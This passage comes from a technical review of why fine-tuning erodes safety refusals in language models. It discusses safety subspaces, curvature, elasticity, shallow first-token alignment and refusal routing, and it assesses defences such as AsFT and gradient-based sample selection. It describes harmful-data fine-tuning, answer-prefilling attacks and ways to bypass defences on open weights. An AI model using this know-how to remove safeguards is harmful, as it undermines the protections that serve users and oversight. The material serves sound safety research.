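The evidence from Llama is also weaker because the researchers could only compare the pre-trained and chat versions, so the change in weights includes everything the chat model learned after pre-training. With the artificial language, they could isolate safety tuning from the earlier training in following instructions.

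### Is there a separate safety subspace?

A small weight change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs suggests that safety might have its own set of directions in weight space. If so, researchers could find those directions and prevent later training from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

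They began with the difference between each aligned model and its pre-trained version. For every weight matrix they found the directions that account for most of this difference, which together form a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems, on harmful examples, or on a mixture of the two. If $U_k$ contains the top $k$ directions, the part of a new update $\Delta$ that lies inside the subspace is

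$$\Delta_{\parallel}=U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta.$$

Harmful updates did not fall inside the subspace more than useful ones did, which suggests that these directions are not specific to safety. As more directions were kept, the share of an update that fell inside grew at about the same rate for harmful and useful data.

The top directions had stronger effects than random ones, but on both useful and harmful behaviour. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on the mixed data. Keeping the part of the update in the top half of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 55% and an average harmfulness of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping a random half of the same directions gave 53% and 1.63. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model scored 47% and 1.55. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are those in which any training has a large effect.

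The pattern is less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the top quarter of the directions raised harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.56, while keeping a random quarter raised it to 1.41. Maths accuracy was 75% both times. The top directions might be slightly more specific to safety, but the differences are small and the other models don't show this as clearly.

Removing directions didn't separate harmful behaviour from maths ability either. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the candidate subspace from an update trained on a mix of maths and harmful examples, the model became both less harmful and worse at maths.

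They then looked for any other subspace that harmful and safety-related updates might share. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^{\top}Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

which is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. For the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the useful and the harmful update. When the researchers tuned the pre-trained models on safety data alone, the strongest overlap was between the useful and the safety update. A separate safety subspace should have given the strongest overlap between safety and harmful updates, since these push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

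This seems to clash with the nearly perpendicular updates that Yang and colleagues found, but the two measures answer different questions. Take the updates

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two updates can affect only a layer's first output but change different weights, which makes them perpendicular as vectors in weight space. They have the same output direction, so their overlap is 1. Harmful and alignment updates can therefore use many of the same directions within a layer and still have a cosine near zero.

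Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. This doesn't rule out the clusters reported in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, because groups of points can spread over the same directions and still have different centres. For example, two groups might scatter around $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. If both spread along both axes, their overlap is 1, but a straight line can still separate them.

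Both studies can therefore be right. Safety tuning may add a small change that responds mainly to unsafe requests, but in directions the model also uses to learn maths, conversation and everything else. Then further training on harmless data could disrupt refusals even if nothing in the data discourages them, and blocking those directions would make the model worse at learning other things. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only fixed linear subspaces, so a method that depends on the input might still separate safety from the rest.

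## Why does further training leave the safe region?

The edge of the safe region is close in some directions and far in most others. Training on harmful examples pushes the weights towards a close edge, because it rewards compliance with requests that the model should refuse. Training on harmless examples also weakens refusals, even though it doesn't reward compliance with such requests.

A low-loss path can't by itself explain why further training leaves the safe region, because training need not follow the path. When a model trains on maths problems, for example, its loss on them may be no lower at the harmful end of the path than at the safe end. An explanation must also include what moves the weights.

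### Curvature that bends the path of training

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that harmless fine-tuning starts in a safe direction and then bends towards an unsafe one. They define alignment loss, $\Delta u$, as the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal answers, and they assume that the safe model starts out answering ideally. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

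$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It records how quickly the probabilities of the answers change as the weights move in each direction. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions, in which a short step changes the answers a lot.

Random updates to a model with billions of weights would do little damage, because they would hardly move the weights along the few sensitive directions. Fine-tuning breaks safety far more often than random updates would, so its updates must have some structure. Springer and colleagues describe this structure with three conditions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the safe model, $\nabla g$ the matrix of its derivatives, and $P$ the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions.

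1. Safety depends on few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Training starts out almost perpendicular to those directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns training towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

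$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

The second condition means that the first term barely moves the weights in the sensitive directions. The third condition means that the second term does move them in those directions, so the movement there grows with $t^2$. Alignment loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore at least in proportion to $\gamma^2t^4$, which is the quartic law.

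A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ be a harmless direction and $y$ a sensitive one, with the safe model at $(0,0)$. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-x-0.1xy$ and the alignment loss is $4y^2$. At first, the fine-tuning loss falls fastest directly along $x$. But once $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ also lowers this loss, so training starts to increase $y$ too. After training time $t$, $x$ is approximately $t$ and $y$ is approximately $0.05t^2$, so the alignment loss is approximately $0.01t^4$. The last column of the table gives the corresponding refusal rate for a model that always refused at first.

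| Training time $t$ | Movement along $x$ | Movement along $y$ | Alignment loss | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 8% |

The loss grows with $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Harmful data would make the gradient point partly along $y$ from the start. The loss would then grow with $t^2$, and doubling the time would only quadruple it. The quartic rise is smooth, but it can look like a sudden failure after a safe start.

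The proof has a gap, though. Its lower bound on alignment loss subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the bound doesn't exclude zero loss early in training. Changing the alignment loss in the example to $4(y-0.05x^2)^2$ shows why this matters. $F$ doesn't change at the starting point, and all three conditions still hold. But the safe weights now lie along a curve that bends the same way as the training path, and at $t=4$ the alignment loss is only about 0.004. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive directions turn as the weights move, and there the law needs $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast those directions turn. Their claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable" is therefore too strong.

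Their experiments test the first condition and the final damage, but not the fourth power. They estimated $F$ from the gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. Some of this dominance comes from the method, since 100 gradients can't give more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and had another model score the harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives some of these scores.

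| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random everyday instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 pieces of bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

For each run they also calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, from the change in weights. When training could change all the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher overlap. One exception was a set of 100 everyday instructions that other researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 without clearly increasing the overlap. With LoRA, the score didn't track harm at all.

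Even where the overlap score works, it shows only that a damaging run ended up in sensitive directions, not whether it pointed there from the start or turned toward them during training. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure $\gamma$, which Springer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for now, or plot alignment loss against training time.

Guo and colleagues provide some outside support for the idea that the starting direction doesn't determine the outcome. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. This is consistent with a path that changes direction later, but also with any account in which general drift is enough to break refusals.

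The curvature account and the path hypothesis are compatible. A training run could bend while the shared loss stays low, and curvature would then explain why training follows that low-loss path, which the path's existence alone does not explain. But the two accounts differ in what they predict for two harmless datasets whose runs move the weights equally far and initially avoid the sensitive directions equally well. If curvature is responsible, the dataset with the larger $\gamma$ should do more damage, whereas the path hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference.

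### A pull towards the earlier model

In another group of explanations, further training tends to return a model to what it was before safety tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They expect further training to damage what a model learned in safety tuning much more than what it learned in pre-training, because pre-training uses far more text.

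They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset $D_1$ and a much smaller one $D_2$, and we add a little new data. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which the model's fit to each gets worse. Their theorem says that, roughly,

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

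If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as safety tuning, further training that worsens the model's fit to the pre-training text by 0.0001 would worsen its fit to the safety data by about 1. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the stiff one less than the weak one.

However, the theorem describes a model that fits all the data at once, whereas real models learn in stages. Suppose there are a million pre-training examples of answers to some request, 10% of them refusals, and 10,000 safety examples that are all refusals. A model fitted to all of these at once would refuse about 11% of the time. A real chat model refuses far more often because safety tuning came last. So the theorem can't fully explain how later training wears refusals away, although the size of the earlier training may still matter.

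Ji and colleagues tested the tendency more directly. They saved several checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, going back gave a lower training loss than going forward. For safety data the gap was often small, such as 0.2730 against 0.2809 for Llama-2-7B. The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

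In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more text.

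This result is hard to explain if fragility depends only on distance from the edge of the safe region, since more safety training should presumably move a model further from that edge. But Guo and colleagues found evidence of the opposite effect when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was 85.7% for the model trained on 256 examples and 59.6% for the model trained on about 10,000. Their attack used harmless data, while the earlier one used unsafe answers, which may explain why the results differ.

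Elasticity also predicts which way a model will move, which the path hypothesis doesn't, because a low-loss path can be followed in either direction. If training pulls models back to their origins, a model tuned to misbehave should drift back towards good behaviour just as readily. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports such a reversal. After fine-tuning on bad advice had made models misbehave broadly, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour. The good advice itself pushed the models towards good behaviour, so the test shows that the change was easy to reverse in both directions but doesn't isolate a pull towards the models' origins.

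#### A direction back in the model's activity

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) studies reversion in a model's internal activity instead of its weights. It defines a reversion direction, which points back towards a reference for the behaviour learned in a large, early phase of training. When the researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data, the change in activity had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with this direction after one update and 0.65 after 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions.

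Beating random directions is weak evidence, because real changes in a network's activity are never spread evenly over all directions. The intervention is better evidence. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmful answers after 100 steps fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The cosine also changed from 0.65 to −0.21. If blocking had only stopped the movement, the cosine should have been near zero, so the activity seems to have moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which may account for part of the benefit. The researchers don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

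This can be reconciled with the weight measurements of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in which harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the line between the unaligned model and the chat model. Many different changes to the weights can cause the same change in activity, so a model can return to its old activity without reversing its earlier weight changes. Both results are compatible with a low-loss path between safe and harmful weights, though they suggest that training wouldn't follow the straight line back to the pre-trained model.

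An experiment could test whether a model loses its refusals because its weights move in the reversion direction or because they move far from the safe model. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a safe model until their weights had moved equally far, blocking movement in the reversion direction in only one. If only the blocked copy kept its refusals, distance would not explain why the other lost them.

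#### What remains after a return

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives a mechanism for the pull at the level of single updates. In ordinary fine-tuning, each update raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of the outputs the model is currently most likely to write. If a model is very likely to refuse, the second effect can weaken refusals even when the training data is unrelated to them.

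The simplest case is an answer of a single word, with updates that act directly on the scores of the words. If $q$ is the total probability of refusing, then $q$ changes in proportion to

$$q(1-q)\left[D-qA+(1-q)B\right].$$

$D$, the driving force, measures how strongly the new data favours the words the model uses to refuse over those it uses to comply. The other two terms make up the rebound force. $A$ is the probability that two independently drawn refusals are identical, and $B$ is the same probability for compliant answers.

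Suppose that a model refuses 95% of the time, that $B$ is 0.01, and that the new data favours neither kind of answer, so $D$ is zero. If the model always refuses with the same word, $A$ is 1 and the bracket is −0.95. If it chooses evenly among ten refusals, $A$ is 0.1 and the bracket is −0.09. The uniform refusals should therefore disappear about ten times as fast at first. (In a real model, the effect also depends on how strongly an update on one prompt carries over to another.)

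To test this, the researchers paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of refusal: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, freely written refusals, and those same freely written refusals reworded in ten styles. Models trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, even when they started from the same safety rate. This happened whether the further training used unsafe answers or Alpaca's everyday instructions. The path hypothesis doesn't predict this difference, although uniform refusals might also leave a model closer to the edge of the safe region.

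Reversing safety training did not fully erase its effect on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained the model on safe answers for up to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until its safety rate returned to its original level. If elasticity were the whole explanation, the length of the safety training should no longer matter at that point. But the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.38 for a model that had never seen them, −1.15 for a reversed model that had 128 steps of safety training, and −1.04 for one that had 1,024. Over a 100-token answer, the difference between −1.38 and −1.04 makes the whole answer hundreds of trillions of times more probable. Other random seeds gave nearly the same numbers.

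In a third stage, the researchers trained the reversed models on safe answers again. Models that had received more safety training earlier recovered faster, although all started this stage with the same safety rate. The same happened when models learned to write positive film reviews, then negative ones, then positive ones again.

Some of what remained may have been style. Another model had written the safe answers, and there is no particular reason why training on unsafe answers would erase that model's vocabulary and phrasing. The safe answers could therefore be more probable even if no caution survived. The faster recovery is stronger evidence that some did, but familiar wording could also speed it up.

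Either way, a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old weights. A harmful model produced by fine-tuning has new weights, so a path from the safe model to the pre-trained one may reveal little about it. These results are compatible with both elasticity and low-loss paths. They also predict that two models with the same refusal rate can need very different amounts of training to become safe again. Measuring the refusal rate or the loss barrier would not reveal this difference.

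### The first few words of an answer

Some explanations don't involve paths. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, safety tuning mostly changes how a model begins its answer, so an attacker only needs to undo that change.

Chat models refuse in very uniform ways. On a test of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained Llama-2-7B has had no safety tuning, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When its answers were forced to begin with the words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The model had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to refuse usually goes on refusing. Safety tuning can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words.

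Researchers compared chat models with their pre-trained versions on harmful answers, token by token. The models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for later ones. Consistent with this, when the researchers wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves and had the chat model continue, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

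The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of continuing harmfully from there. If these are 1% and 50%, the model gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. Fine-tuning that raises the first probability to 90% makes the model answer harmfully 45% of the time, even if the second stays at 50%.

Harmful fine-tuning seems to work this way. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the highest loss and by far the largest gradients. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions had changed most at the start of its answers. The argument is weaker for harmless data. Everyday examples also begin with helpful openings, which could displace refusals, but only if the effect carries over from harmless requests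 to harmful ones.

In some models, the effect also fades more slowly than the phrase "a few tokens" suggests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. With a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, suppression averaged 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100. Presenting the training examples in stages raised that average to 9.0, so how far the effect extends into an answer depends on how developers train the model.

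This account is compatible with the path hypothesis and could explain why a harmful model is so close to the safe one, since the change in weights only has to alter the probabilities of a few opening words. Unlike the path hypothesis, it also predicts that a harmful model anywhere along a path will refuse to the end if it is forced to begin with a refusal, however far its weights have moved.

Guo and colleagues ran a version of this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. For the model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples, starting each answer with an apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. For the model trained with only 256 extra safety examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The prediction holds well for the first model but only partly for the second.

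### Harmful content that no longer triggers a refusal

The apology test can't show that a model's ability to recognise harmful requests survived fine-tuning, because the pre-trained Llama-2, which had never had any safety tuning, also stopped answering when its answer began with a refusal. Guo and colleagues infer from the test that this ability must have survived, because an apology contains no knowledge about safety. They conclude that the fine-tuned model has only lost the connection between recognising and refusing, which they call routing.

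As further evidence, they converted the internal activity at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In the safe model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher. So fine-tuning hadn't erased the refusal signal, but something else outweighed it.

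They then copied activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activity restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had in the safe model, but the word scores are computed directly from that activity, so copying it was bound to restore almost everything. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying them restored less, so the later layers of the fine-tuned model must have been turning a state that should lead to refusal into one that leads to compliance.

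*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support from ordinary chat models. It interrupted harmful answers at various depths by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer. It was much weaker in the activity at the words of the answer itself. Evidently, a model's internal activity can mark an answer as harmful while the model continues to write it. This also ties routing to the account of the first few words, since the signal is strongest where the decision to refuse normally happens.

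Guo and colleagues also tried to explain why the connection breaks so easily. They used the same kind of matrix as Springer and colleagues and took its largest eigenvalue in each layer as a measure of sharpness. Safety training had made most layers about a hundred times flatter, measured on harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made the last layer 11.2 times sharper, compared with 1.2 times for a model trained on science questions. They think this sharpening makes refusals sensitive to small updates.

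This argument has a problem, because the sharpness was measured after fine-tuning, when the model had already stopped refusing many requests. The loss of refusals may itself have raised the sharpness. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability with respect to its score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the refusal. The matrix uses squared gradients, and $(1-p)^2$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.0025 when $p$ is 95%. Raising $p$ from 50% to 95% can therefore flatten the landscape a hundredfold without any other change, and lowering it sharpens the landscape again. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the middle layers kept getting flatter after fine-tuning while the last layers became sharper.

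The quartic law assumes that safety depends on a few sharp directions. Guo and colleagues' measurements support the idea that the directions are few, since the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science questions. But if safety training makes those directions a hundred times flatter, alignment loss under the quartic law is a hundred times smaller at any given moment. Because that loss grows with the fourth power of time, the flattening delays the failure only by a factor of about three.

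If the routing account is right, the damage should lie mainly in the late layers. Researchers could test this by copying only the weights of the last few layers from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and measuring refusals. Most refusals should return, and they should also return along a path that changes only those layers. Under the path hypothesis alone, the change could be anywhere in the network. Routing could also explain why a path is short, because redirecting a signal may take a much smaller change than removing the knowledge behind it.

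A broken connection to refusal could explain why a model stops refusing when fine-tuning also damages its general ability, but a low-loss path couldn't. Guo and colleagues saw both kinds of damage when they fine-tuned all of Llama's weights. Either account could explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost most of its refusals after 100 harmless examples while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

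## Does changing the landscape make safety harder to undo?

If geometry explains why a little training removes refusals, then changing the geometry should change how much training is needed to remove them. Several defences try to change it, so we can treat them as tests of this explanation. Some widen the safe region before anyone fine-tunes the model. Others steer fine-tuning away from the region's nearest edges, or move the model back into the region afterwards.

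A defence can work for reasons that have little to do with geometry. Many defences add safety data or reduce how far the weights move, and either change could preserve refusals regardless of the shape of the safe region.

Who runs the fine-tuning also matters. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can set the learning rate and add penalties, while the customer supplies only the data. Someone who downloads the weights controls the whole training process. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a defence that works during or after fine-tuning, so only changes made before release can protect it.

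### Training for a wider region

Chen and colleagues designed a training method, the GO optimiser, to widen the region in which a model keeps its abilities. It minimises the average loss of noisy copies of the model:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\log p(x\mid\theta+\epsilon).$$

For each training example, the method adds fresh random noise to every weight, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights where the loss also stays low nearby.

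They pre-trained small GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, using either GO or the standard AdamW optimiser. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raised the loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.68 for AdamW, but only from 3.11 to 3.19 for GO. After 300,000 steps of pre-training, they also fine-tuned models on Alpaca's everyday instructions. This raised the loss on web text from 2.94 to 3.49 for AdamW and from 2.97 to 3.37 for GO, so GO reduced forgetting by about a quarter.

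This experiment isolates the effect of geometry fairly well. Both models trained on the same text, and the GO model learned the new instructions almost as fast as the other. It also forgot less when both models had moved equally far from their pre-trained weights, so a smaller weight change can't explain the difference. However, the experiment measured how well small models predict ordinary text after harmless fine-tuning, not whether chat models keep refusing harmful requests.

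A wider region also strengthens Chen and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, which grows in proportion to the noise $\sigma$ that a model tolerates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee was too weak to cover even their short harmful run, which moved the weights by 0.071. To guarantee a safety score of one half at that distance, the model would need to tolerate a $\sigma$ of about 0.055, roughly eighteen times the 0.003 it tolerated. Even then, an attacker could raise the learning rate and move the weights further. The guarantee also applies to the average score of noisy copies of the model, and an attacker has no reason to add noise.

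Fan and colleagues prepare for the worst small change instead of an average one. Their sharpness-aware unlearning solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the unwanted material, $\ell_r$ is the loss on everything it should retain, and $\delta$ stands for an attacker's change to the weights. Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take too much computation, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises $\ell_f$ fastest. For small $\rho$, this gives

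$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

Training therefore favors weights where forgetting is effective and the gradient is small. An attacker's first step from those weights recovers little, but the gradient can grow as the weights move away, and the approximation doesn't cover those later steps.

The relearning results fit this. The method slowed the attack but didn't stop it, and its advantage over ordinary unlearning shrank from 13 percentage points after 20 examples to 8 after 60.

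Both methods unlearned the same material, so extra safety data is an unlikely explanation. The distance from the original model could still matter, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further. To isolate the effect of flatness, researchers would have to compare a sharpness-aware model with an ordinary one that is equally far from the original.

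### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

Instead of widening the safe region, AsFT tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. This is the method that Yang and colleagues built on their finding of a narrow safe corridor. Let $d$ be the difference between the aligned and unaligned models' weights, and $\Delta W$ the change during fine-tuning. AsFT adds a penalty on the part of the change that is perpendicular to $d$:

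$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-C)\,\Delta W\|_2,\qquad C=d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top}.$$

They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 training examples from a news classification task, some of which they replaced with harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that were unsafe and the percentage of news articles classified correctly.

| Harmful share of the data | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, AsFT | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, AsFT |
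|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 20 | 46.8 | 6.0 | 83.8 | 82.8 |

The protection is large and hardly affects task performance. It also worked on other models, lowering the share of unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.2% to 5.2% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

These numbers don't show that the alignment direction is responsible, however. Harmful updates, like random ones, are almost perpendicular to $d$, so more than 99.99% of such an update's length falls under the penalty. The penalty therefore acts almost like a penalty on the size of the whole weight change. (This treats $d$ as one long vector. If $d$ were a square weight matrix of full rank, $C$ would be the identity and the formula would penalise nothing.)

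As a check, the AsFT paper reverses the penalty so that it restricts movement along $d$, and the share of unsafe answers stays high at every strength tested. The paper presents this as evidence that direction matters. But updates have hardly any length along $d$, so the reversed penalty had almost nothing to restrict, and the result would be the same if only the size of the update mattered. A better control would be an ordinary penalty on $\|\Delta W\|$, strong enough to give the same total weight change as AsFT.

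Another version of AsFT offers better evidence about direction. When the unaligned model isn't available, this version uses harmful data to identify harmful directions and guides fine-tuning away from them. With 10% harmful data, it lowered the average rate of unsafe answers across five dataset sizes from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT reached 3.2%. Blocking a few directions should leave most of the weight change free, so a smaller weight change is less likely to explain the improvement. But blocking the direction in which harmful examples push the weights may simply prevent the model from learning those examples.

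AsFT also remained effective across different learning rates and dataset sizes. These tests are relevant to a company that lets customers upload training data, because the company can keep the penalty in place. They have little relevance to open weights, since an attacker can set $\lambda$ to zero.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A company could also keep the same training objective and drop the examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each example's gradient at the safe model. They suspected that examples with long gradients pull the model back towards its pre-trained behaviour.

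They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, choosing the examples in three different ways. The table gives the attack success rate (%) and the VISAGE score, which measures the safe region around a model (higher is better).

| Examples chosen | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE |
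|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1 | 78.5 | 3.2 | 67.7 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 57.0 | 9.8 | 52.8 |
| Medium gradients | 5.8 | 65.5 | 4.9 | 59.3 |

In a longer test, the models learned four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The method first discarded examples with unusually high or low loss in each batch, then kept the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median length. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate averaged 10.2% with this method, compared with 36.7% when training used all the data. Training on a random 20% gave 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of examples rather than their number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 18.3% with the method, 44.2% with all the data and 31.9% with a random 20%.

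No safety examples were involved, so they can't explain why the selected examples did less damage to the model's refusals. The selected examples may have done less damage because they changed the model less overall. After training on these examples, which had medium gradients, Llama's predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.06, compared with 0.14 after training on the examples with the longest gradients.

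Bach and colleagues tried to rule out gradient size as an explanation by clipping, which caps the gradient's length without removing any examples. The best setting lowered Qwen's attack success rate only to 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor hardly changes how far the weights move, so clipping is a weak test of whether movement matters. Comparing models at equal weight distances would be more informative.

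Their audit of the examples suggests an explanation that doesn't need a safe region. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the examples with the largest gradients, 54.6 in those with medium gradients, and 201.7 in those with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with brief answers, whereas chat models usually write at length. The first three tokens make up about 26% of an 11.5-token answer but 5% of a 54.6-token one. If refusals depend mainly on the opening words, training on short answers should disturb refusals more.

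The results for the shortest gradients also fit this explanation. Selecting them gave Qwen an attack success rate of 8.4%, slightly lower than with medium gradients, though the model learned the tasks slightly less well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by selecting long and medium gradients from answers of the same length.

All of this fine-tuning data was harmless. An attacker could choose harmful examples with medium gradients, or skip the selection altogether.

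### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

A method from an overlapping team repairs a model after harmless fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, raise the loss on harmful text while keeping the loss on the new task from rising by more than 0.1. They choose the direction of each update with

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

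where $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and $H_{\text{retain}}$ describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, with task loss $\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$ and harmful loss $x+y$. A plain gradient step from the origin moves equally far along both, so raising the harmful loss by 1 raises the task loss by 12.6. Multiplying the step by the inverse curvature of the task loss divides the movement along $x$ by 100. Raising the harmful loss by 1 then raises the task loss by only 0.5, because most of the movement is along $y$, where the task loss rises more slowly.

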